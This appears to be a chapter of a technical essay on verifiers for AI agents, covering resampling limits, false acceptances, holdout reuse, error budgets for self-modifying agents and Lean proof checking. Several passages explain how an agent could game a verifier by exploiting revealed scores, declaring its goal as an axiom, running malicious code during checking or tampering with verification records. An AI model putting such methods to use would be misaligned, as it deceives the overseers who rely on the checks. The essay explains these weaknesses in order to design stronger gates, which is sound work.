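Real sets of tasks are often mixed in this way. Iyengar analysed 10,000 answers by the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH collection. The model was right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

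With enough tries, the model found at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, a measure called coverage. But its most common answer was right for only about 43% of them. Majority voting works as a verifier only when the right answer is also the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, adding votes only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

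Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied the problem in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models of the time write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They used the exercises' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also truncated every number to an integer passed because the original tests contained only integers.

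More attempts cannot raise a model's accuracy above its precision, the share of its accepted programs that are correct. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model cannot match it, however many times it tries. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

The accepted programs of weaker models were wrong more often, but the tests didn't necessarily miss a larger share of their mistakes. Iyengar measured f on the same exercises for 17 models and found that it rose with ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, their precision is 88% and 97%, so the strong model's output is still better. But on a task that neither can solve, the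 same tests support three tries by the weak model and none by the strong one.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of the mixture, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13). The tests have t = 1 and f = 0.25, so precision is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones on every try. The table shows results for 1,000 tasks, where the search on each task stops when the tests first accept a candidate.

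| Try | Hard tasks among those remaining | Precision at this try | Right answers so far | Wrong answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 644 | 172 |
| 3 | 97% | 42% | 672 | 211 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% | 688 | 236 |
| No limit | – | – | 716 | 284 |

Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. By the third try, almost all the remaining tasks are ones where most acceptances are false, even though the agent and the verifier have not changed.

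In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one, and had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the solutions found the same upward trend but far fewer errors, at most 24% in the hardest group.

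Their explanation starts from the acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts one try in N on some problem, and f is the same on every problem, the false share of those acceptances is (N − 1)f/(1 − f). With f = 0.05, this is 5% at N = 2 and 37% at N = 8. It reaches 100% at N = 20, because the verifier then accepts candidates only as often as it would if they were all wrong. The experts' figures rise more slowly, which is not surprising, because f surely varies between problems and a first success on the eighth attempt does not show that the true rate is one in eight.

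### What a wrong answer costs

Iyengar's formula implies that more tries never make the result worse, but Stroebl and colleagues report that the best number of tries is often below ten. The two findings are consistent because Iyengar counts a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, while Stroebl and colleagues penalize wrong answers.

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost c, and ignore the cost of computing. The expected value of a search on one task is

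(tp − c·f(1 − p)) / s × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Only the last factor contains N, and it always grows as N increases. The agent should therefore keep trying until something passes if the rest is positive, and should not start if it is negative. The break-even precision is c/(1 + c), which is 80% when a wrong answer costs four times what a right one is worth. With t = 1, f = 0.01 and c = 4, the agent should search without limit on any task where p is above about 3.8% and skip the others.

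The best number of tries falls between these extremes only when nobody knows which kind of task the agent is facing. In the table for Llama 3.1 8B, when c = 1, the value per 1,000 tasks is 449 after one try, 472 after two and 461 after three, so two tries are best. When c = 2, one try is best, and when c is above about 5, the model should not be used at all.

The experiments gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues replayed the recorded programs in 1,000 random orders and averaged the value at each N up to 200. With c = 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At low values of c, the best number was much higher for some models, whose share of wrong answers rose slowly. These figures come from 2024 models and tests, but the reasoning applies to any agent that faces a mix of easy and hard tasks.

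Recognising the hopeless tasks and giving up on them would be a better response to such a mixture than limiting every task to five tries. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examines how to divide a fixed number of attempts between tasks. If a task already has k attempts, one more is worth most when the task's success rate per attempt, p, is 1/(k + 1), so the best division gives no attempts to tasks with a p far below that. On the hardest set of problems, choosing tasks by a related model's past success rates raised the share solved from 14% to 27%, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without such records, no method did noticeably better than trying the unsolved problems in turn.

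False acceptances largely cancel this gain. With f = 0.05, 16 attempts produce at least one wrong acceptance on 56% of tasks the model cannot solve, and the search treats those tasks as solved. In Bae's simulations, the gain fell by about 40% at f = 0.02 and almost vanished at f = 0.05. The models solved these problems on 1–9% of attempts, and Bae concludes that f must be well below that success rate.

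Someone who chooses N by plotting success against it and picking the highest point has searched through many results and kept the best, which Mayo warns against. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how many answers it takes to do this safely, with error margins that hold for every N at once. For 100 questions and every N up to 64, 6,400 answers are enough to draw the curve. A standard design needs 192,000 to guarantee the curve to within about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, while their own method needed about 79,000. Showing that seven tries beat five therefore takes far more data than most evaluations collect.

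### Verifiers that give scores

Many verifiers return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both f and t, so the agent needs more tries before anything passes. With such a verifier, a wider search can make the result more reliable, because the extra tries let the operator set a stricter threshold. The table uses invented but plausible rates, with p = 0.01.

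| Threshold | t | f | Precision | Average tries to first acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.05 | 15% | 17 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.001 | 83% | 167 |
| Very strict | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 91% | 910 |

To keep the risk on a hopeless task at α, the operator has to raise the threshold until f is about α/N. This is the Bonferroni correction applied to candidates, and it resembles Glymour's advice to raise the pass mark for severity as the sample grows.

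How far this can go depends on the highest scores. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that as the threshold rises, precision approaches a limit set by the ratio t/f among the very top scores. If that ratio settles at r, the limit is

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

If r stays at 1,000, the value it reaches in the table, precision remains at 91% however strict the threshold becomes. If some right candidates score higher than every wrong one, precision reaches 100% after a finite number of tries. The same limits apply to the common practice of taking N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

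Small searches reveal almost nothing about how a verifier will perform in large ones. With a lenient threshold, success depends on how well the verifier rejects obviously bad candidates, but in a very wide search it depends on how the verifier ranks the few best-looking ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to a given budget are generally compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfection, even for verifiers whose scores behave regularly. In one of their experiments, on a school mathematics question, two verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy at first and then diverged widely. A trial of a scored verifier on ten candidates per task therefore doesn't show that it is safe to allow ten thousand.

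In Iyengar's data, one scoring system that combines many weaker verifiers picked correct answers to 86–93% of the problems in MATH-500, another set of competition problems, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same system was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

When an agent has few tries, strict verification can lower its success rate. On a set of software repair tasks, accepting only patches that the verifier scored above 0.5 reduced the share of problems fixed in one try from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good patches and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method chose no verifier for one try, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. This comparison again treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. Where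 wrong patches do damage, the filter may be worth using even for a single try.

An operator can also readjust a scoring model's threshold when the agent changes, which a fixed set of tests does not allow. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker model on MATH-500, using 19 scoring models as verifiers. At a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's with 16 of the 19 verifiers. After each threshold was adjusted so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the same was true of only 9, no more than expected by chance.

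### The base-rate objection

Severity doesn't account for the base rate, which critics of severe testing consider a serious fault. If an agent is right once in a thousand tries, only 9% of the candidates that pass a test with t = 1 and f = 0.01 are right. Calling such a candidate well tested seems to encourage people to rely on it.

*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) turns this objection into a limit on whole fields of research. The odds that a claim is true after a positive result equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the test's power to its false-positive rate. Pollanen calls this ratio leverage, and for a verifier it is t/f. The table shows the leverage needed for 95% precision and the highest f that could provide it even if t were 1.

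| Base rate p | Leverage needed | Highest f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 171 | 0.0058 |
| 0.01 | 1,881 | 0.00053 |
| 0.00001 | 1.9 million | 0.0000005 |

Larger samples do not solve the problem if the significance level stays at 5%. They raise power towards 1, but leverage (power divided by the false-positive rate) still cannot exceed 20. With a base rate of 10%, at most 69% of significant findings can then be true, and with a base rate of 1%, at most 17%. Geneticists solved the problem by lowering the significance level. Pollanen estimates that only 17% of findings were true in the older studies of individual candidate genes, which used the 5% level. Scans of the whole genome use a level of 0.00000005, and with a base rate of one in 100,000, about 99% of their findings should be true. The base rates are assumptions, but the contrast is too large to depend on their exact values.

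Pollanen also describes a penalty for mixing likely and unlikely hypotheses. With a leverage of 16 and a base rate of 10%, precision is 64%. If half the hypotheses have a base rate of 2% and the other half 18%, the average of the two precisions is only 51%. But if researchers test each hypothesis once, 64% of all their positive findings will still be true, because most of those findings come from the likelier half. The share falls to 51% when an agent retries every task until an answer passes, because hard and easy tasks then contribute equally many answers. The same effect made the wide searches above less reliable.

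Testing one claim repeatedly is worse than trying new candidates, because retesting gives the claim another chance of being accepted but no new chance of being right. In another of Pollanen's examples, flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate for a hypothesis from 0.05 to 0.20, which cuts precision from 64% to 31%. If the researcher may repeat the analysis without limit until it succeeds, precision falls to the base rate. An agent does the same when it resubmits one candidate to a verifier whose verdict varies by chance, as the models in the Epoch AI study did by repeating nearly identical training runs.

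Requiring candidates to pass several independent tests has the opposite effect, because the tests' leverages multiply. Two tests with a leverage of 16 each have a combined leverage of 256, enough for 95% precision at a base rate of about 7%. This assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, but model judges often make related ones.

Mayo replies that error rates in a population do not measure how well a particular claim was tested. Her example is Isaac, a student who passes a demanding set of college-readiness tests. Suppose ready students always pass and unready ones pass 5% of the time. If only one student in a thousand in Isaac's town is ready, the probability that a student there who passes is ready is about 2%. On the critics' reasoning, his excellent results would be evidence that he is *not* ready, while identical results from a student in a better town would be evidence that the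 student is ready. Mayo objects that the tests examined both students equally well, and that the town's record describes the process of picking students at random, not Isaac in particular, even if he was picked that way.

The critics can rightly answer that 2%, though low, is still twenty times the starting probability, so the results do count in Isaac's favour. But Mayo's example also raises the question of which population to use. Isaac belongs to a town, a school and a family, each with a different record, and the probability depends on which one is chosen.

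Agents face the same difficulty. In the table for Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of all programs accepted within three tries are right, but only 42% of those accepted on the third try are. A program that passes on its third try belongs to both groups, so either figure could be given as its chance of being right. Someone who knew that the task was hard would put that chance at 37%.

The critics have the stronger case in one respect when the verifier is used as a gate. Mayo accepts base-rate calculations for routine screening, such as checking luggage, where the aim is to manage a stream of items. An agent's output is usually such a stream, and its base rate is a real frequency that an operator can estimate by checking a sample. An operator who knows that p is one in a thousand would be foolish to release everything that passes a test with f = 0.01.

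Mayo's point matters more when the task is new. Nobody has a meaningful base rate for proofs of a famous conjecture, and past success on easier problems is a poor substitute. In such cases the verifier's f is a better guide, if it holds for this agent's mistakes. The limit of α/f tries does not require an estimate of p, because it assumes that every candidate is wrong.

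## Searches that respond to the verifier's verdicts

The limit of α/f tries holds only if f, the false acceptance rate, stays the same for every candidate. An agent that sees the verdicts can break this condition, because it learns about the particular tests as well as the task.

### How a score stops being evidence

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose hidden answers are coin flips, so no method can truly be right more than half the time. An agent submits lists of random guesses and sees the score of each. The scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The agent could keep the best list, or it could keep every list that scored above 50% and answer each question by majority vote among them. Each of those lists agrees with about 50.6% of the hidden answers, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

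| Lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy of either on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The trick needs only one adaptive step, because only the final list depends on earlier verdicts. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that it inflates the score by an amount that grows like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers. Picking the best of the k lists inflates the score by an amount that grows only like √((log k)/n).

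A score of 61% is 14 standard deviations above chance, so a list fixed in advance would almost never reach it by luck. But the majority vote over 1,000 lists scores about 61% almost every time, so in Mayo's terms, the claim that the agent beats chance has passed with a severity near zero.

An analyst can do the same thing by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a seemingly careful analyst in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 holdout examples set aside for checking. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Because the holdout set had helped choose the attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on that set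 but 50% on new data.

Agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools run the same risk. The survey *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the common search methods all select revisions by measured performance, so the revisions they accept can overfit.

### Revealing less of each verdict

Dwork and colleagues show how to bound the probability of a wrong pass by counting the sequences of replies the agent could have received. If the replies so far total b bits, there are at most 2^b such sequences, so there are at most 2^b candidates that a given agent might submit next. If each of these has a probability of at most f of wrongly passing the hidden tests, the one the agent submits has a probability of at most 2^b × f of doing so.

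Suppose the verifier runs each program on 1,000 hidden inputs drawn at random. A program that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs passes all of them with probability at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the agent learns only whether each program passed, and stops at the first acceptance, every verdict before a given try must have been a rejection. Seeing the verdicts therefore adds nothing to the risk, and the chance of accepting such a program within 1,000 tries is at most about 4%.

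If the agent also learns how many inputs each program got right, a rejected program can receive 1,000 different replies. The bound for the second try alone is then about 4%, and from the third try on it exceeds 100%, which makes it useless. The agent may never exploit the scores, but we can no longer use the calculation to rule that out. A verifier that reveals the failed inputs gives the agent even more information.

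The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues applies this idea to scores. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the hidden holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the holdout score is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

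The number of queries it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In their simulation, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the truth, and the analyst could still find real patterns when there were any. But the guarantee they proved requires far more data than the simulation used. By their theorem's constants, answering 1,000 queries to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, takes about 17 million holdout examples. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter variant that gives only yes-or-no answers.

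Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It reveals a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.1, an entrant can receive only about ten new scores, however many submissions they make. For k submissions and n hidden answers, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 hidden answers, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by about 13%, while √(k/n) grows 32-fold. No method can achieve an error below the order of √(log k/n).

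This guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 submissions, it ensures accuracy only to within about 22 percentage points. The Ladder did much better in experiments, showing only a small bias under the majority-vote attack. It ranked 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality prediction contest on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle nearly the same way as the ordinary leaderboard did, because the entrants had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a holdout set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

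The protection weakens if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An operator who runs many copies of an agent and lets them share scores has the same problem.

### An error budget for lasting changes

Another approach is to collect new evidence for each serious candidate. This matters most when an agent modifies itself, since each accepted change affects what it proposes next. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and a total error budget, δ. Their procedure has five steps:

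1. The agent proposes changes in any way it likes and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate. The system freezes the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule.
3. Before anyone sees new results, the system reserves part of the budget for this attempt. For attempt k, the reserved level can be δ/[k(k+1)].
4. The verifier compares the candidate with the current version on freshly drawn tasks.
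5. If the candidate passes at the reserved level, it replaces the current version. Otherwise the current version stays. The level is spent either way.

With δ = 0.05, the levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042 for the first three attempts and 0.00045 for the tenth. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K levels add up to δ × (1 − 1/(K+1)), which never exceeds δ.

The proof that the budget holds is short. Call an attempt bad if it installs a change that is not an improvement. Whatever has happened before attempt k, the test passes a non-improving candidate with probability at most α_k, the level reserved for it. The probability that attempt k is bad is therefore at most α_k. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. So

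P(at least one bad attempt) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The attempts need not be independent, and the agent can arrive at a candidate in any way, because the evidence comes only after the candidate is frozen. This turns Popper's idea of conjecturing freely and testing strictly into a rule with a definite error rate.

The guarantee holds only if failed and interrupted attempts count, restarts don't reset k, and the agent has no way to alter the verifier or the records. The tasks may come from a fixed pool if the system makes a new random draw each time, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

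### A test that can stop at any time

An ordinary significance test fixes the number of observations in advance, and its error rate rises if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they are favourable. Wu and colleagues use a test that works like a bet and allows the tester to check the results continually.

Suppose the candidate either wins or loses each comparison with the current version. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets a fifth of her money on the candidate each time, so a win multiplies her money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the game is fair at best, and her expected money never exceeds one dollar. She therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, she could stop once she reached 20 dollars and expect to end with more than one dollar, which is impossible in such a game.

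The test accepts the candidate when the tester's money reaches 1/α dollars. Since the bound covers the whole game, she can check her total after every comparison and stop at any point. At the first attempt, with α = 0.025, she needs 40 dollars, which takes at least 21 wins in a row. At the tenth attempt she needs 2,200 dollars, which takes at least 43 wins in a row.

A bad choice of stake can make the test miss real improvements, though it never raises the false acceptance rate. For example, a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons is a real improvement, but with a stake of one fifth, the gambler's gains barely offset the losses and the money tends to stagnate.

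### What the gate gained and what it cost

Wu and colleagues first tested the procedure on a small problem where they knew the right answers. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions, and proposals could change only how finely it divided the range. Each run had 40 rounds of proposals. The first rule adopted any change that did better on a quick screen of eight tasks. The second also required each change to pass a betting test at the 5% level, but set no overall error budget. The third used the error budget. The table gives results from 2,000 runs at each of two tolerances for error in the integral.

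| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a non-improving change | Tasks solved at the end | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5% test for each change | none | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Error budget | none | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | none | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 5% test for each change | none | 60.96% | 859 |
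| 0.0001 | Error budget | none | 60.96% | 1,021 |

At the looser tolerance, the budget prevented the errors that screening made but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately worked just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. At the tighter tolerance, screening alone made no errors, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

In a second set of simulations, with randomly generated gains and losses, separate 5% tests accepted at least one non-improving change in 3.4–4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15–0.2% under the budget. Nearly all the extra non-improving changes accepted without the budget had no effect, and at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful one. The budget lowered final performance in all four settings. Where the largest possible gain was small, it accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for the separate tests.

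These results favour separate tests, but they don't guarantee a low overall risk of passing a useless candidate. If 40 useless candidates each had a full 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 87% of runs. The simulated risk was much lower partly because fewer than four zero-effect candidates per run got through the quick screen to the test. An agent that has learned to pass the screen would send many more to the test.

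The budget's main drawback is that it lowers power, the probability of accepting a real improvement. For a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons, Wu and colleagues calculate a power of 28.7% at the 5% level and 4.6% at the level reserved for the tenth attempt. A better test could raise the 4.6%, but to no more than 14.6% with 512 comparisons.

They also ran the procedure on an image classifier, for two attempts. In each, the system trained three versions with different learning rates and picked the best on development data. The first pick gained 11.7 percentage points on the development images and 11.9 on fresh draws, so it replaced the original. The second gained 0.43 points in development but lost 0.02 on fresh draws, and the gate rejected it. Two attempts provide little evidence about long-run error rates, but the second shows how a small development gain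 can disappear on fresh data.

### When an agent designs the tests

The error budget depends on someone having written a sound test. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, have language-model agents design the tests too. In their system, POPPER, one agent proposes an experiment that bears on a hypothesis, and another carries it out and reports a P-value. The system converts each P-value into a betting factor, 1/(2√p) in their worked example, and multiplies the factors together. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate. They use an error rate of 10%, so the threshold is 10.

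In the example, the system tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first experiment looked for physical interactions between the relevant proteins and found none (p = 1), which halved the stake to 0.5. The second found that the genes' activity was correlated across tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the stake to 2.67. The third failed to run and, judging by the published total, halved the stake again. The fourth linked rare variants of the gene to immune traits (p = 0.00047), which raised the stake to about 31, and the system accepted the hypothesis.

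On three collections of hypotheses, POPPER accepted 8–10% of the false ones and 58–64% of the true ones. When Huang and colleagues combined the P-values with a classical formula that does not allow for adaptive stopping, the share of false hypotheses accepted rose to 17–31%. But POPPER's statistical method protects only against errors in combining results. With the weaker model Claude Haiku 3.5 in charge of the experiments, the system accepted 23% of false hypotheses in one collection and 78% in another.

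A severe tester would also object that POPPER tries to refute only the claim that there is no effect, never the main hypothesis. It assumes that if the gene does *not* regulate interleukin-2, each experiment will find nothing, but two genes can be active in the same tissues without either regulating the other. A separate model call filters out experiments too loosely linked to the hypothesis, and it rated 85% of proposals as strongly implied, compared with 77% for human raters. The measured error rates don't resolve this objection, because Huang and colleagues measured them on data they had shuffled to remove any relationship, including misleading ones.

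### Why a strict gate may stop accepting anything

The reserved levels shrink towards zero, so each attempt must pass a stricter test than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) met this problem in regulation. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, they asked which updates an automatic policy should approve, since a manufacturer may want to keep updating software that, for example, spots blocked blood vessels in brain scans.

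They first show the danger of a policy without an overall limit. Suppose each update may be up to 5 percentage points worse than the last approved version on one measure if it is better on another. One update gives up 2.5 points of sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) for 1.25 points of specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared), and the next does the reverse. Each pair of updates then lowers both measures by 1.25 points. In their simulations, a policy that compared each update only with its predecessor regularly allowed this gradual deterioration, which drug regulators call bio-creep. Comparing each update with every previously approved version controlled the deterioration.

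An error budget that must last forever causes the opposite problem. Each test uses up part of it and none is restored, so eventually almost no update can pass, which statisticians call alpha-death. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 steps, so that the budget used by older tests becomes available again. A second policy restores some of the budget whenever an update proves superior. In simulations both policies prevented most bio-creep and still approved useful updates, but neither limits the chance of a bad approval over the software's whole life. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), adds that such error control fails if the patient population changes over time.

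Wu and colleagues prove a version of alpha-death for their gate. If each attempt can use only a fixed number of win-or-loss observations, even an excellent candidate's chance of passing is at most a constant C times its reserved level. The levels add up to at most δ, so the expected number of acceptances over infinitely many attempts is at most C × δ, and the gate accepts only finitely many changes. With 512 observations, C can be as large as 2^512, so the bound is too loose to predict when acceptances will end.

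This result does not apply to a gate that can collect more evidence for later attempts, and the extra evidence needed is modest. The table shows how many comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a candidate that wins 55% of them, with δ = 0.05. It uses a sample-size formula from Wu and colleagues for a simpler test with a fixed number of comparisons.

| Attempt | Reserved level | Comparisons |
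|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | about 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | about 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | about 5,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000000000005 | about 9,300 |

The millionth attempt requires less than five times as much evidence as the first, so a very long adaptive search is feasible with a steady supply of fresh tasks. The size of the improvement matters much more than the number of attempts, because halving the improvement quadruples the number of comparisons required.

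Improvements tend to get smaller as an agent gets better. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study changes to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their first rule adopts a change if it helps enough on tasks the agent used to fail and alters performance little on tasks it used to pass. To be safe, the rule counts the whole permitted alteration as a loss. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, the permitted alteration is 5 percentage points and the allowance for measurement error is 6. The highest success rate at which the rule can approve any change is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.06, or 89.5%, so it can approve no further changes for this agent. A second rule raises that ceiling by measuring each candidate's losses. But Cai and colleagues prove that for any reliable rule, the number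 of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

In one experiment on data-science programming problems, only 2 of 288 proposed changes passed validation. Re-evaluation on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the changes met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. These estimates are noisy, but further runs confirmed that one rejected change raised overall performance by at least 5.6 percentage points. Validation on 48 tasks had put its gain on previously failed tasks at 14.6 points, measured as a share of all tasks. The change was rejected for lack of evidence, because the lower confidence limit on that gain was only 3.8 points and the rule required 5.

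A gate can also go unused because it takes too long to run. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds a software-repair agent called SEA around a fixed error budget. Its gate for changes to the harness extends the one in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. SEA searches for repairs using tests it writes from the fault description, and the official tests serve only for the final measurement. In single runs on 52 faults, SEA's methods raised the number repaired from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. The harness gate did not contribute to these gains, because Sengupta left it out of the live runs to save time. There is also no proof that the error budget still holds when an agent's own changes alter the tasks it later faces.

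## What a proof checker catches in formal mathematics

Error budgets and hidden tests compensate for a verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong candidate. A proof checker is supposed to never accept one. If it works as intended, f is zero, so N × f is zero for every N, and an agent can search as widely as it likes and read every verdict. How close Lean comes to this depends on how it checks a proof and on what else has to work for its acceptance to mean anything.

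### How Lean checks a proof

Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a type that determines how it may combine with others. The number 3, for example, has the type of natural numbers. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bertrand Russell introduced type theory after his own paradox had shown that careless reasoning about sets leads to contradictions. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement is an expression, called a term, of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Here is a theorem in three lines:

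```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that for any statements p and q, if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The second line assumes a proof h that p and q both hold. The left part of h proves p and the right part proves q. The third line combines them in the opposite order to produce a term of type q ∧ p.

Suppose an agent forgets to change the order and writes h.left before h.right. The first position requires a term of type q, but h.left has type p. Since p and q could be any statements, the types don't match, and Lean rejects the proof with a message that points to the mismatch. Resubmitting the same proof ten thousand times would not help, because the check is deterministic. Ten thousand different attempts to prove a false statement, such as "if p or q holds, then both hold", would also fail, because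 no term has that type if Lean's logic is consistent.

The check doesn't depend on where a term came from. In the example, "intro" and "exact" are tactics, small programs that build a term step by step. Other tactics run long automatic searches, and a language model can write the tactics or the whole term. A separate program, the kernel, then checks the finished term. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), calls the part of Lean that builds terms untrusted by design. The kernel has to reject any bad term by itself.

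### What an acceptance rests on

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, provided that the trusted base is sound. The kernel is only one part of that base.

Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, one of which makes two statements equal if each implies the other. But an author can add more, so an agent could declare as an axiom the statement it was supposed to prove. The kernel would accept the result, so a gate must also inspect the list of axioms, which Lean can print for any theorem. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. Anyone who trusts set theory with those axioms therefore has little reason to distrust the type theory.

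Some proofs contain calculations too long for Lean's kernel to repeat. Lean can run such a calculation as compiled code and accept the answer as an additional axiom. Trusting the proof then also means trusting the compiler and every low-level routine the calculation uses. Such proofs can be identified from their list of axioms, and many verification gates reject them.

The build environment matters because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. A malicious file could interfere with the kernel's memory or delete the user's data. Faults in the ordinary software around the kernel can have a similar effect. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault that the security firm found, with the help of GPT-5.6, in a function that cuts up strings of text. The fault made Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof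 of the theorem, whose real proof runs to millions of lines. The kernel's rules were not at fault, and Lean's developers have since repaired the function.

Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, guards against these problems. A person writes the statement in one file, and the agent writes the proof in another. Comparator processes each file in a sandbox, a sealed environment with few permissions, and exports the results as plain data. It checks that every definition in the statement is the same in both exports and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then passes the exported proof to the kernel. If the proof passes all these checks, the agent has proved the formal statement, though that statement may still differ from what the person meant.

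### Kernel bugs and independent checkers

Lean's kernel had very few known soundness bugs (faults that let it accept a false proof) until AI models became good at finding them. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 reported one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and Comparator prevents that.

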